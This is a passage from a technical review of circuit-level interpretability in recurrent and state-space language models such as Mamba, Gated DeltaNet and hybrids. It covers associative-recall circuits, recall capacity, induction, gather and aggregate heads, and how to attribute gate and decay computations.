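Plots for several model sizes show that the trained models have almost exactly this structure. All the blocks that should be zero are close to zero. The two remaining blocks are more complicated than the identity, which Koren and colleagues attribute to a refinement that reduces noise. The state also stores pairs that are not facts, such as "6 B", where a value precedes the next key. The trained models keep keys and values in orthogonal subspaces, so a query for a key never matches such a pair, and a stored pair of two keys adds nothing to the logits of values. As a result, only key-value pairs contribute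 noise. The hand-built weights lack this selectivity and recall less.

Decay changes which products of weight matrices are invariant under a change of state coordinates. In Mamba-1, every state coordinate has its own decay rates, so one can rescale or reorder the coordinates but not mix them. It is therefore natural to analyze each coordinate's rank-one term separately, because summing them into W_CᵀW_B loses information. Mamba-2's recurrence would allow any invertible change of key coordinates, but applying SiLU to each coordinate removes that freedom. The delta rule on its own allows only rotations and reflections, because W_KᵀW_K must also stay the same.

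### Reading the state as a table of facts

The same idea makes the state readable, which in the simplified model is a matrix of numbers with no visible pattern. Koren and colleagues multiplied the state by EᵀP_out on the value side and by W_C Ê on the query side to get a table with a row for each possible output token and a column for each possible query. This table was close to the ideal one, which has a one where each value's row crosses its key's column and zeros elsewhere. They compare the state to a hash table, a data structure that stores items under compressed keys.

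The clean table is weaker evidence than it first appears, because in this linear model a token's column approximates the logits the model would produce if that token came next. A model that answers every query correctly must therefore already have its largest entries in the right places. It is more informative that the table appears only after decompression on both sides. An earlier theoretical construction gave each key its own coordinate in the state, which would need decompression only on the value side. The trained models instead spread every fact over all the key coordinates.

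### The convolution as built-in key composition

An induction circuit in a transformer uses key composition to link two attention heads. These heads are in different layers, as Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) note in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, but a single Mamba layer can do the work of both. The convolution supplies the previous token before the layer forms its key, so the composition happens within one layer and appears as the nonzero block of G_kq.

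An ablation by Koren and colleagues shows that a one-layer Mamba needs its convolution to mix tokens in order to recall facts. They started from an ordinary one-layer Mamba without layer normalisation, removed one component at a time, and trained each version from scratch on sequences with 16 facts. Accuracy stayed at 1.00 without the decay, without the output gate, without the activation, and with the convolution cut from width four to two. At width one, where the convolution no longer mixes tokens, accuracy fell to 0.06. That is about one in 16, the expected score for a model that remembers which values appeared but not which key each belonged to.

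In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) tested the one-layer account by intervening on two-layer models. They replaced the relevant key in the prompt, which made the models fail, and then restored the original internal vector at a single position between the two layers. Restoring it at the value's position should repair the answer if the first layer only attaches keys to values, whereas restoring it at the query's position should do so if the first layer has already looked up the answer.

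Restoring the value's position brought the probability of the right answer back to 100 percent in the transformer, but only to 5.4 percent in the largest Mamba. Restoring the query's position in that Mamba returned the probability to its original 90.3 percent. DeltaNet also did the lookup in its first layer. Based, a model that alternates convolution layers with linear attention layers, needed two layers, as the transformer did. Mamba failed at the task without a convolution, and its accuracy jumped when the convolution's width rose from one to two.

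Nine of the ten Mamba models that learned the task differ from the circuit above in where the convolution moves information about a key. It goes to the position of the next key, two tokens later, rather than to the position of the key's value. These models had the default convolution width of four, so the window at the next key covers both the earlier key and its value, and the layer can store both there. A window of width two would not include the earlier key. The block structure of G_kq may therefore be specific to the shorter convolution, and a standard Mamba may use other blocks of the larger table.

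The shortcut comes from the convolution, not the recurrence. Arora and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single attention layer learned induction once it had a convolution of width two. Mamba can also work without the convolution when a fixed offset is not enough. On a second task, where the distance between a key and its value varies, a Mamba without convolutions reached 93.4 percent and used two layers the way a transformer does.

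The update equations of other models suggest which of them have the shortcut. RWKV-7's token shift lets a key contain the previous token, so one layer should be enough for induction. Mamba-3 and xLSTM 7B have neither a convolution nor a token shift, and both store every value under a key from the same token, so they should need two layers, as transformers do. All of these experiments used small models trained on artificial tasks, so they don't show which circuits pretrained models use.

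### How many facts fit in the state

From the circuit, Koren and colleagues derive a formula for how often the simplified model recalls correctly. With N key coordinates, model width D, N_f facts and a vocabulary of V tokens,

accuracy ≈ Φ( √(ND / (a N_f + N)) − √(2 ln V) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The constant a is 1 for a single query and about 5/4 for the multi-query task. The right answer has a logit of about 1, and every other token has a random logit with variance (a N_f + N)/(ND), because each compressed fact leaks slightly into all the others. The largest of V random logits lies about √(2 ln V) standard deviations above zero, and recall succeeds when the right answer exceeds it.

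For example, with 1,024 tokens, 16 facts and 16 key coordinates, the formula predicts 50 percent accuracy at a width of about 31 and 98 percent at a width of about 74. ND has to grow in proportion to the number of facts times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Koren and colleagues prove that no recurrent model with a fixed-size state can improve on this by more than a constant factor at a given numerical precision, because its state has to be different for every possible list of values. Recall in their multi-layer models depended only on the number of layers times N, so depth helps as much as state size.

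Trained linear models followed the curve closely at moderate sizes. But with vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens and contexts of up to 4,000, accuracy fell faster than predicted as the vocabulary grew, with a slope between 1.18 and 1.56 instead of the predicted slope of 1.

The full nonlinear Mamba followed a curve of the same shape, but with the parameter *a* at about half its value in the linear model, as if it had half as many facts to store. Koren and colleagues fitted that value to the data rather than deriving it. The agreement supports the claim that N and D limit both models in the same way, but it does not explain what the nonlinear parts contribute. In pretrained Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters, recall also declined as the prompt contained more facts. The largest model did best, but the smaller ones did not rank in order of size.

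The simplified layer also has no way to forget. When Koren and colleagues paired each key with several values in turn and asked for the latest, a single layer did no better than picking one of those values at random, because they had all accumulated under that key. Two layers solved the problem. The first read back the stored value, and the second wrote the difference between the new value and the old one, the same update the delta rule makes.

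Koren and colleagues say the main limit of their theory is that gating, nonlinearities and the step size enter only through the constants. Their main task also requires little gating. Every fact appears once and the model may have to recall any of them, so decay could only hurt, and the ablation shows that the model does no worse without it. Ordinary text contains much that a model should forget, so the decay inside the QK product may matter far more there.

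## What circuits have been found in trained recurrent language models?

Researchers have traced circuits in pretrained Mamba models and in hybrids that combine attention with Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet layers. A circuit is a small set of a network's components and connections that produces a particular behaviour. Most known circuits retrieve information from earlier in the text. Researchers found nearly all of them by overwriting internal values and observing how the output changed. Multiplying weight matrices, as Koren and colleagues did for their one-layer model, is much rarer. The experiments therefore show which parts of a model matter and what passes between them, but seldom how the weights produce the behaviour.

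### Edges between Mamba layers

Every Mamba layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the input to layer j is a sum with one term for each earlier layer. To test the connection from layer i to layer j, one runs the model on a second prompt that differs in one detail, records layer i's output o_i′, and swaps it into the input of layer j alone:

x_j − o_i + o_i′

The swap is exact whatever gates layer j contains, and layer j recomputes its gates from the altered input. This kind of edge therefore covers every effect the earlier layer can have on the later one, whether through values, keys, queries or gates.

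*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applied such methods to mamba-370m, a pretrained model with 48 layers. In the task, one sentence introduces Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, the next says that Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to someone, and the model should name Lucas as the recipient. The model succeeds about 96 percent of the time.

Replacing the input of one layer at one position changed the answer most at layers 0 and 39, counting from 0. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso then looked for layers that move information between tokens. They gave every layer's convolution values from the altered prompt, then restored the layers one at a time until accuracy reached about 90 percent. Layer 39 was always restored first, and layer 15 also appeared in every final set. Layer 0 was missing from 82 percent of the sets, so it mostly processes each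 token in place, although the model can't do the task without it.

Within layer 39, the convolution delays the names. Altering each of its offsets separately showed that a name enters the state one token after it appears in the text. The names can also be edited. For each name, the signal entering the state was averaged over 50 to 100 examples. Subtracting the average for the name in the prompt and adding the average for another gave the new name the higher logit more than 95 percent of the time.

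Ensign and Garriga-Alonso take this as evidence that the layer represents names linearly. But Mamba computes the key, the step size and the value from the same signal, so the edit changes all three. Its success doesn't show which of them identifies the name.

Averages from the three name positions in the first sentence were interchangeable, but much less compatible with averages from the second sentence, where names appear for the second time. This model's convolution reaches back only two tokens, too few to distinguish a second mention from a first, so an earlier layer must already have marked the repetition. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso do not identify which layer does this or how later layers turn layer 39's output into an answer.

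An automated search over the edges also produced a sparse circuit with 88 percent accuracy on new examples. In a related circuit, cutting all of layer 39's outgoing edges except those at the last token lowered accuracy only from 85.2 to 83.8 percent. Layer-level edges thus work in Mamba much as they do in a transformer.

### Induction with a one-token delay

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) looked for induction in mamba-130m, a pretrained 24-layer model. Their prompts had the form "A B … A", where the model should predict B, with 8 to 128 tokens between the two As. They replaced one internal value at a time with its counterpart from a prompt with a different B, and let the change reach the output only along chosen routes.

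Replacing layer 17's state just before the second A lowered the logit of B by 8.1 to 10.2, depending on the distance. Replacing layer 20's state had a weaker effect, which fell from 2.0 at the shortest distance to 0.7 at the longest. In Wang and colleagues' results, replacing layer 12's state also lowered the logit by about 2 at distances of 64 and 128, more than replacing layer 20's did there. They nevertheless leave layer 12 out of their circuit and describe the layers other than 17 and 20 as mostly irrelevant.

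They then traced layer 17's state back to the tokens that produced it. Replacing the signal that enters the state one token after B lowered the logit by 9.1 to 16.8, while replacing it at B or two or three tokens after it had almost no effect. Both A and B reach the position just after B through the convolution.

The circuit that Koren and colleagues worked out stores the pair at B itself, but other studies have found the delayed version. Wang and colleagues found it in mamba-130m on indirect object identification, and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found it in layer 39 of mamba-370m. It also matches the small Mamba models of Arora and colleagues, in which key information moves to the next key, directly after the value. Nobody has explained the delay. In mamba-370m, the convolution's farthest offset is always zero, which Ensign and Garriga-Alonso attribute to a probable bug in the training code.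 The remaining three offsets are just enough to cover A, B and the token after B.

Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm. This is fair as a description of the steps, because both models attach B to A and later retrieve B by matching A. But Mamba, unlike transformers, performs both steps in a single layer, layer 17.

The circuit also implies a prediction about the weights, which they did not test. Of the layer's 16 QK matrices, the one that pairs the token two places before the write with the reader's current token should perform the match. The OV matrix for the token one place before the write should copy B. A test would have to hold the SiLU's sigmoid factor fixed.

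### One layer or two

Experiments by Arora and colleagues show how much a circuit can depend on the training task. The researchers varied the number of layers and confirmed that Mamba needs only one for associative recall, while attention needs two. A one-layer Mamba reached 96.3 percent accuracy and a two-layer Mamba 91.3 percent, but one-layer attention failed to learn the task. In three-layer Mamba models, the lookup usually formed in the first layer, sometimes in the last, and never in the middle.

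Arora and colleagues first call Mamba's method direct retrieval rather than induction. They then find that the convolution attaches the key to its value before the state stores them, and conclude that Mamba does perform induction. Which label applies depends on whether induction is defined by having two steps or two layers.

Associative Treecall tests a model on one link in a tree-structured string generated by a random grammar, with varying distance between key and value. Without its convolution, Mamba switched to two-layer induction on this task but failed at associative recall.

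Variable distance may not be the only reason. Matching is much easier in the tree task because its vocabulary has only 20 tokens, compared with 8,192 in the recall task. Some of the tree task's answers can also be guessed from the grammar. When Arora and colleagues held back a fifth of the question-answer pairs from training, their largest attention model's accuracy fell from 95.6 percent on familiar pairs to 68.1 percent on new ones. Mamba's result on the tree task still shows that its recurrence can support two-layer induction, so its failure on associative recall is more likely due to training than to a limit of the architecture.

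### Gather and aggregate heads

*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) studies larger pretrained models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam answered with a letter. It describes a two-stage circuit. A gather head condenses each answer option into the last token of its line. At the end of the prompt, an aggregate head in a later layer reads these summaries and picks out the correct option.

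To find the heads, they removed layers from the end of each model until its score collapsed, then restored the last layer removed. In the final two layers of the shortened model, they kept only the heads that seemed critical. The table gives MMLU accuracy in percent, where guessing scores 25.

| Model | Both stages kept | Gather removed | Aggregate removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (transformer) | 66.3 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
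| Llamba-8B (Mamba-2) | 58.9 | 42.2 | 38.0 | 29.8 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B (Mamba-1) | 52.3 | 35.9 | 39.4 | 25.0 |

In Llama, the gather and aggregate stages are each a single head, and removing either one reduces the model to guessing. Bick and colleagues report the same collapse for all three models, but the two recurrent models, Llamba and Falcon-Mamba, collapse only when both stages are removed. With one stage left, these two models still score 11 to 17 points above chance. Their stages are also less concentrated, since Llamba has one gather head and two aggregate heads, and Falcon-Mamba has four channels for each stage, out of 8,192 per layer.

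Bick and colleagues also tested what the heads read by restricting the gather heads to text within each answer option and the aggregate heads to the summaries. MMLU accuracy did not fall. In a recurrent layer, this restriction sets chosen coefficients a_ij to zero, so the experiment is a rare use of the unrolled layer to test a circuit in a large pretrained model. Without the restriction, the coefficients were smoother than Llama's attention weights and spread onto neighbouring tokens.

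The evidence from Llamba is weaker than it looks because Llamba learned by imitating Llama, and its gather and aggregate heads appear in the same two layers as Llama's, 16 and 17. Falcon-Mamba had no transformer teacher and still developed both the gather and aggregate stages, in layers 35 and 36 of 64.

This two-stage circuit seems to contradict the one-layer lookup of Arora and colleagues. Bick and colleagues attribute the disagreement to shallow models and artificial tasks. Arora and colleagues suggest that natural text may favour the kind of two-layer induction they saw in Mamba without a convolution. The two circuits also do different jobs, because an answer option can be several tokens long, and a short convolution could not gather it in a single layer even if it handled adjacent pairs perfectly.

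Bick and colleagues ranked all heads by their importance for looking up values in a list, then removed the top ones from the full models to see how widely retrieval is spread. Removing 20 heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score from 68.1 to 38.1, while removing 30 lowered Llamba-8B's only from 60.7 to 58.1. They conclude that retrieval in Mamba-2 is spread over many weak heads. However, Llamba's perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 4.1 to 7.4, so the removed heads did contribute to its predictions.

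Bick and colleagues traced much of the gap between the two architectures to one layer. They trained each layer of a Llamba model separately to imitate the matching Llama layer, and the assembled model scored 33 percent on MMLU. Replacing layer 17 with Llama's original raised the score to 50 percent. With only one attention head from that layer, the score reached 44 percent, and with two it reached 50. Replacing most other layers made little difference or lowered the score.

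### Recurrent layers that write attention queries

In hybrid models, attention appears to perform the aggregate stage. In Zamba2-7B, which has mostly Mamba-2 layers, Bick and colleagues disabled nine attention heads at the final position, and MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3 to 34.9 percent. This might suggest that the recurrent layers contribute little to retrieval.

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, found that the recurrent layers determine what attention looks up. They studied Qwen3.5, which uses Gated DeltaNet, and Granite-4.0, which uses Mamba-2. Each prompt listed eight pairs such as "cherry=steel" and asked for the value of one key. Qwen3.5-9B repeats a block of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. When Zeng and colleagues cut the model off at different depths, its answers stayed at chance until the cut came after the attention layer at position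 19, which they call the reader.

They then took two prompts with the same list but different questions, and copied one block's output at the final token from the first prompt into the second. Copying the output of the block just before the reader made the model answer the first prompt's question in 99 percent of cases, while copying any other block's output had no effect. With two other prompt formats, the success rates were 97 and 98 percent. Further tests showed that the block mainly changes the reader's query, not the keys of the listed items. In the transformer framework, this is query composition, with a recurrent layer as the source.

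Deleting the same block, by contrast, lowered the reader's attention to the right item from 0.83 to 0.06, yet the model still answered every question correctly because later attention layers recovered the answer. A study that used only deletion and measured only accuracy would have missed the block's role. The smaller models had less redundancy, and deleting the corresponding block lowered accuracy to 13 percent in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to zero in the smaller Granite model.

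The earliest recurrent block plays a different role. Deleting its recurrent layers ruined retrieval, but replacing them with a linear map applied to each token separately did not reduce accuracy on this task. The same replacement raised perplexity on ordinary text from 10.6 to 44.7, so it does not work in general. Layer 0 of mamba-370m was similarly essential but rarely needed to move information between tokens.

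Zeng and colleagues replaced the query-writing blocks of Granite with those of Qwen3.5-9B, and retrieval accuracy reached 92 to 94 percent without changing either model's weights. The blocks must therefore produce similar information despite their different update rules. It is less clear how a block computes the query. Copying the block's recurrent state also redirects the answer, so the state carries the target. Multiplying the block's output weights into the reader's QK matrix would show how much of the query arrives directly and how much passes through the MLP layers in between.

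### Heads, channels and blocks as units

The right unit for describing these circuits varies between studies. Zeng and colleagues worked with blocks of consecutive layers because deleting or copying any single recurrent layer except the first had little effect. In larger Qwen3.5 models, query writing is spread over a chain of blocks, each guiding a different attention layer.

In Mamba-1, a channel is a poor counterpart to an attention head because all channels in a layer share the same key and query matrices. A mechanism that Bick and colleagues attribute to four channels of Falcon-Mamba may therefore depend on key and query weights that thousands of channels share.

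Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, made the opposite choice and treated a whole Mamba-1 layer as one head. They looked for function vectors, which are average head outputs that represent a task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding these vectors to a model's activations can make it perform the task without examples in the prompt. This worked in Mamba-1 but had little effect in Mamba-2, and in two hybrid models most of the benefit came from attention heads. They speculate that Mamba-2 learns from examples by another mechanism. However, the heads being compared differ greatly in size, since a Mamba-2 layer in one of the hybrids has 64 of them. Adding vectors to equal percentages of heads only partly corrects for this.

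The evidence for RWKV concerns features and does not establish a circuit. Wang, Ge and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Mamba and on Pythia, a transformer of similar size, and matched each Pythia feature to the Mamba feature that was active on the most similar tokens. The average correlation was 0.74, close to the 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different random starts. Correlations were slightly lower for a small RWKV-4 model. But similar features can take part in different computations. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba and transformer circuits have a similarity of 0.78 in their activations but only 0.23 in their functions.

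Nobody appears to have published a comparable circuit for the mLSTM, although its query and key weights are the easiest to read. Its lack of a convolution suggests that induction takes two layers. If so, one could look in the weights of xLSTM 7B for the link from the first layer's output to the second layer's keys.

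## How can the computation of the gates be analysed?

A gates-fixed expansion treats each gate as a recorded number and leaves out how the model computed it. Most current layers apply a linear map to the token's vector, pass the result through an activation function to get a gate, and multiply the gates of successive tokens. The linear map splits exactly into contributions from earlier layers. If the decay is a single number or a diagonal matrix, the product splits exactly into contributions from individual tokens. The activation function does not split, which causes most of the difficulty.

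### Decay adds up in the logarithm

Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 compute a head's decay at token t as

α_t = exp(−λ δ_t), with δ_t = softplus(z_t) and z_t = wᵀx_t + b

The rate λ, the vector w and the bias b are learned, x_t is the normalised residual stream vector, and δ_t is the step size. Mia and Amini (2026), in *Forget Faster, Think Shorter*, describe δ as the head's clock and λ as how much it forgets per tick. Between tokens j and i, the gates keep a share

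α_{j+1} ⋯ α_i = exp(−λ (δ_{j+1} + ⋯ + δ_i))

The logarithm of this share is a sum with one term for each token after j, so each token contributes its own part of the total decay, regardless of token order.

Suppose λ = 1 and the next three tokens have step sizes 0.2, 1.5 and 0.1. Together they multiply the state by exp(−1.8) = 0.165. Without the middle token, the factor would be exp(−0.3) = 0.741. The middle token therefore contributes 1.5 of the 1.8 units of log decay, which is a factor of 0.223. The percentages of the state that the tokens would each remove alone, 18, 78 and 10, cannot be added in this way, because they sum to more than 100.

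With a diagonal decay, as in Mamba-1 and RWKV-6, the same sum holds for each coordinate separately. The calculation assumes that removing a token leaves the other step sizes unchanged. This is true in the first layer of a Gated DeltaNet or Mamba-2 model, where a token's step size depends on that token alone. The assumption can fail in later layers, because removing a token changes the outputs of earlier layers at the tokens after it.

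Mia and Amini used this structure to edit trained models. They multiplied every λ by a factor κ, which raises every retained share to the power κ. With κ = 2, the 0.165 above becomes 0.027. In Qwen3.5-2B, the edit changes only 288 stored numbers. It mainly shifts weight from old tokens to recent ones, because these models normalise each head's output, which cancels most of the overall loss of magnitude.

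With faster forgetting (κ = 2), three Qwen3.5 models wrote 11.7 to 18.6 percent fewer reasoning tokens on held-out mathematics problems, with no detected loss of accuracy. Slower forgetting lengthened the reasoning by up to 61 percent and lowered accuracy in 17 of 18 settings. Some models became more accurate at κ = 2, mainly because more answers finished within the 34,000-token limit. With a limit of 81,920 tokens, the reasoning was still about a fifth to a quarter shorter, and accuracy was 0.2 to 1.4 points below the original. The experiment is good evidence that the overall rate of decay affects how deployed hybrids behave. It does not show which tokens open the gates, because the edit does not change w or b.

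### Gate composition

An earlier layer can influence a later one through its gates as well as through its queries, keys and values. This makes a fourth kind of composition, which one can call gate composition. The gate's input z_t is linear in the residual stream, so once the normalisation is fixed, every earlier layer adds its own term to it. In a two-layer model whose first-layer heads have coefficients a^h_tj, the input to a second-layer gate is

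z_t = wᵀW_E t_t + Σ_h Σ_j a^h_tj (wᵀ W_OV^h W_E) t_j + b

We can analyse how head h affects a later gate by inspecting wᵀ W_OV^h W_E, a row with one number for each vocabulary item. Each number gives how much that token raises or lowers the gate's input when head h reads it. The direct term, wᵀW_E, is another such row and shows which tokens raise the step size by themselves. Both rows are smaller than a query-key table, which needs a number for every pair of items. If head h belongs to a gated recurrent layer, its output gate is part of W_OV^h and has to be held fixed.

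For example, a first-layer head might detect that a quotation has closed and write a vector that w reads strongly. The second layer would then clear its state at the end of every quotation. This gate composition changes how much information the state keeps from every earlier token, whereas key composition would change how later queries match the position where the quotation closed.

In Mamba-2, the step size also scales the write, so one row describes both how much a token erases and how strongly the layer stores it. Gated DeltaNet has a separate projection for its write strength β, which gives a second row. An output gate has one value per coordinate, so its product is a matrix instead of a single row.

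The edge experiments in Mamba do not isolate gate composition, because each swap also changes the later layer's values, keys and queries. A direct test would swap the vector only inside z_t and keep the original vector for the other projections.

### Where additivity fails

Softplus is the first obstacle. When λ = 1, the decay is exactly the sigmoid of −z_t, a special case that *M²RNN* (2026) also derives for the forget gate of a nonlinear recurrent model. Suppose the bias is −3 and two earlier layers each add 2 to the gate's input. The gate keeps 95 percent of the state with neither layer, 73 percent with one and 27 percent with both. Whichever layer is counted first therefore appears to remove 22 percentage points, and the other appears to remove 46. Contextual decomposition, an older method for LSTMs, averages over such orders.

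Softplus is easier to analyse when its input z is far from zero. When z is strongly negative, softplus(z) is close to e^z, so each upstream contribution multiplies the step size by its own factor. The contributions add when z is strongly positive, because softplus(z) is then close to z. Neither approximation is accurate near zero, where a gate is changing from mostly closed to mostly open.

In Mamba-1 the SiLU comes before the gate's linear map, so the rows of gate effects are exact only when the sigmoid factors are fixed at their values on one text. The same is true of the query-key products. The convolution also gives each gate one row for each of the four tokens in its window.

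The sum over tokens no longer holds under the delta rule, because the rule's erasing matrices depend on the keys and generally do not commute. Mia and Amini prove that in Qwen3.5 these matrices never increase the size of what a token stored, so the product of decays is an upper limit on what survives. Much less can survive in practice. With a constant decay of 0.99, half of a stored value remains after 69 tokens if all later keys are orthogonal to its own. If every later token writes to the same key with β = 0.5, half is gone after one token. Explaining forgetting in Gated DeltaNet therefore requires the key-key products as well as the step sizes.

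### Gates compared with attention scores

The transformer's counterpart is the feature-pair decomposition of attention scores by Kamath and colleagues. With a sparse autoencoder's features, plus a bias and an error, standing for each residual vector, a score becomes

s_ij = Σ_a Σ_b f_a(i) f_b(j) (d_aᵀ W_QK d_b) + terms with the bias or the error

where f_a(i) is the activity of feature a at position i and d_a is its direction. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) makes the division of labour explicit: the bracket comes from the weights alone, and the text supplies only the activities.

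Kamath and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow. Some heads scored highly when the colour on the query side fitted the banana on the key side, and others when it did not. They found no clear evidence that the model first works out the banana's colour and then compares it with the stated one, as they had expected. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer to "No". The eigenvalues of W_QK were mainly positive for the heads that detect a fit and mainly negative for the others, which supports this account of the heads without relying on the autoencoder's features.

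Lists of pairs are sometimes short. In a model trained further to attend sparsely, *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) traced how features for "large" led to the prediction "small" in a prompt about opposites. Five key-query pairs carried 80 percent of the attribution. Such analysis is still far from routine. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) freeze the attention patterns in *CLT-Forge*, a software library for tracing circuits, and list attribution of those patterns as future work.

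For a gate, the same decomposition needs only single features:

z_t = Σ_a f_a(t) (wᵀ d_a) + b + error

If 100 features are active at each token, an attention score has 10,000 pair terms, while a gate's input has 100 terms. Gates also have no softmax that makes one position's gate depend on another's. But gates are harder to analyse over long spans, because an attention score involves two positions, while the decay across 1,000 tokens involves 1,000 gates, each with its own list of features and its own softplus. The log-decay sum shows which few tokens contributed most to the decay, and therefore which lists are worth reading.

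### Carrying nonlinear steps along a path

Instead of freezing a nonlinear function, one can approximate it separately around each of its inputs. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, do this with jets, which are Taylor series cut off at a chosen order and treated as functions. Let x̄ be the sum of the contributions x_1, …, x_N, and let J^k f(x_i) be the order-k jet of f around x_i. For weights w_i that are not negative and sum to one,

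f(x̄) = Σ_i w_i J^k f(x_i)(x̄) + O(r^{k+1})

where r is the largest weighted distance between a contribution and the total. Each term on the right belongs to one contribution, so it can serve as a path. In a network with two residual blocks, expanding the second block and then the output layer gives four paths, as in the linear case, plus a remainder.

In the softplus example, two layers each contribute 2 to a gate with bias −3, so the true step size is softplus(1) = 1.31. The zeroth-order expansion evaluates the gate with each contribution alone and gives 0.31. The first order adds the slope and gives 0.85, and the second adds the curvature and gives 1.24. Higher orders do not always help. If each layer contributed 4, the total would lie outside the range in which the Taylor series converges, and adding orders would eventually increase the error.

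Chen and colleagues warn more generally that remainders may not vanish at higher orders, and they present the method as a way to rewrite a computation rather than approximate it. Networks whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, are an exception because their first-order expansion is exact, although the weights w_i have to change with the input. Softplus resembles the ReLU away from zero, so gates far from their threshold should be the easiest to expand.

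The empirical support comes from transformers only. In one example from GPT-Neo 2.7B, the expanded logits had a cosine similarity of 0.993 with the real ones. But Chen and colleagues chose the weights to minimise the remainder on that same input, and cosine similarity doesn't measure errors in overall size. Their ablations are more informative. They inferred from the paths that certain MLP layers promote the ending "-ing". Removing one such layer lowered the ending's logit by 14.61 in Llama-2-7B, but by only 0.58 in OLMo-7B.

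*DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two complete runs, one on the original prompt and one with the tokens of interest masked, instead of using a Taylor series. When both the old state and the retention gate differ between the runs, the method assigns each a signed part of the change in what the layer retains. It treats the write gate the same way. It averages the two possible orders of change within each Gated DeltaNet layer, so the tokens' contributions add up to the measured change in the response's log-probability. A token can therefore receive negative credit for making the model forget something useful.

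On Qwen3.5-9B, DeltaTrace beat an earlier method, FlashTrace, on 9 of 13 tasks in a test that deletes tokens in order of importance. When ranking sentences for questions that combine several facts, it recovered all the supporting facts in 95.8 percent of cases, compared with 58.3 percent for FlashTrace. The deletion test may favour DeltaTrace because it masks tokens with the same end-of-text marker that DeltaTrace uses for its comparison run. The recovery results avoid this problem because they rely on annotated evidence. Liang and colleagues do not report how much of the credit passes through the gates.

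### Gates that open at boundary tokens

The most detailed study of gates in pretrained models concerns tokens that mark boundaries. Many transformer heads put much of their attention on the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink, because their weights must sum to one even when nothing in the text is relevant. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) describes a counterpart in Mamba called the state sink, where step sizes are unusually large at newlines and at the start-of-text marker. No normalisation forces these large steps, because each gate can open independently of the others.

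They measured the gate's input before the softplus, the quantity that splits into upstream contributions. A channel or head counted as a start specialist if its average input was at least 0.5 higher on the opening marker than on ordinary tokens, and no other class of token passed the same threshold. In the largest Mamba-1 (2.8 billion parameters), 29.4 percent of channels qualified. In the largest Mamba-2 (2.7 billion), only 5.0 percent of heads did, while 35.4 percent responded to two classes.

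In the smallest Mamba-1 model, 76 percent of the channels in layer 0 were start specialists, and the gate in that layer depends only on the last few tokens. In the largest model, 10 percent of the layer 0 channels were start specialists, and the most specialised layer, at 92.9 percent, was a later one. Gate composition could explain such responses in later layers, but so could the token's own embedding, which is still present in the residual stream. The products described above would distinguish between these two explanations, but Jiang and Zhang did not compute them.

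The experiment tested whether these specialist units matter by disabling them and measuring the loss on the first eight tokens after the marker. Disabling them raised the loss by 2.13 nats more in the largest Mamba-1, and 1.84 nats more in the largest Mamba-2, than disabling the same number of random units. Each additional nat means that the model gives the right token about 2.7 times less probability.

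In Mamba-2, however, heads other than the specialists also have this effect. A second set, chosen for highest activation, shared only 13 of 254 heads with the first, but disabling it had at least as large an effect (2.40 nats against 1.70 in a matched comparison). The shared heads do not explain this agreement, because after Jiang and Zhang removed them from both sets, at least one of the remaining sets still had a clear effect in every combination of model and target. A researcher who used only one of the two selection methods would have reported a circuit and missed the other.

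They suspect the cause is Mamba-2's single step size per head, which makes all of a head's channels respond to boundaries together. Grouping Mamba-1's channels at random into units as coarse as Mamba-2's heads did not reproduce Mamba-2's pattern, so coarse units alone do not explain it. Differences in head size, state size and training data could still explain it.

The table compares three interventions on the start specialists to separate the effect of the gates from that of the heads that contain them. It gives the rise in loss, in nats, after each intervention.

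| Model | Step size zeroed | Step size set to its median | Output removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1, 130M | 3.02 | 0.30 | 3.97 |
| Mamba-1, 2.8B | 1.71 | 0.39 | 1.87 |
| Mamba-2, 1.3B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.49 |
| Mamba-2, 2.7B | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.73 |

The first column does not compare the architectures fairly, as Jiang and Zhang acknowledge. In Mamba-1 they set the step size itself to zero, so the channels stored nothing and could hardly contribute to the output. In Mamba-2 they zeroed only the part that depends on the text and kept the bias. The median column gives a fairer comparison, and it shows a modest effect in Mamba-1 and almost none in Mamba-2. On this measure, stopping the most distinctive gates in Mamba-2 from varying with the text makes little difference. Newlines are a partial exception in Mamba-1, where using the median increased the largest model's loss by 3.03 nats, although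 random channels mattered more than the specialists in three of the newline comparisons.

The same heads and channels were also essential for retrieval. Jiang and Zhang hid a fact in a text of 1,024 tokens and counted a trial as successful if the model gave the answer's tokens a high enough probability. Both of the largest models succeeded in all 30 trials. They succeeded in none with the start specialists disabled, and in all 30 with a random set of equal size disabled. In a stricter control, which disabled other units with generally large gate inputs, Mamba-2 still retrieved the fact every time but Mamba-1 always failed. The collapse is therefore specific to units that respond to the opening marker in Mamba-2, but not in Mamba-1. Nobody has repeated the retrieval test on Mamba-2 with only the start specialists' step sizes held constant, which would show whether retrieval depends on the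 gates or on something else these heads compute.

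## Can the gates be written into the expansion instead of being held fixed?

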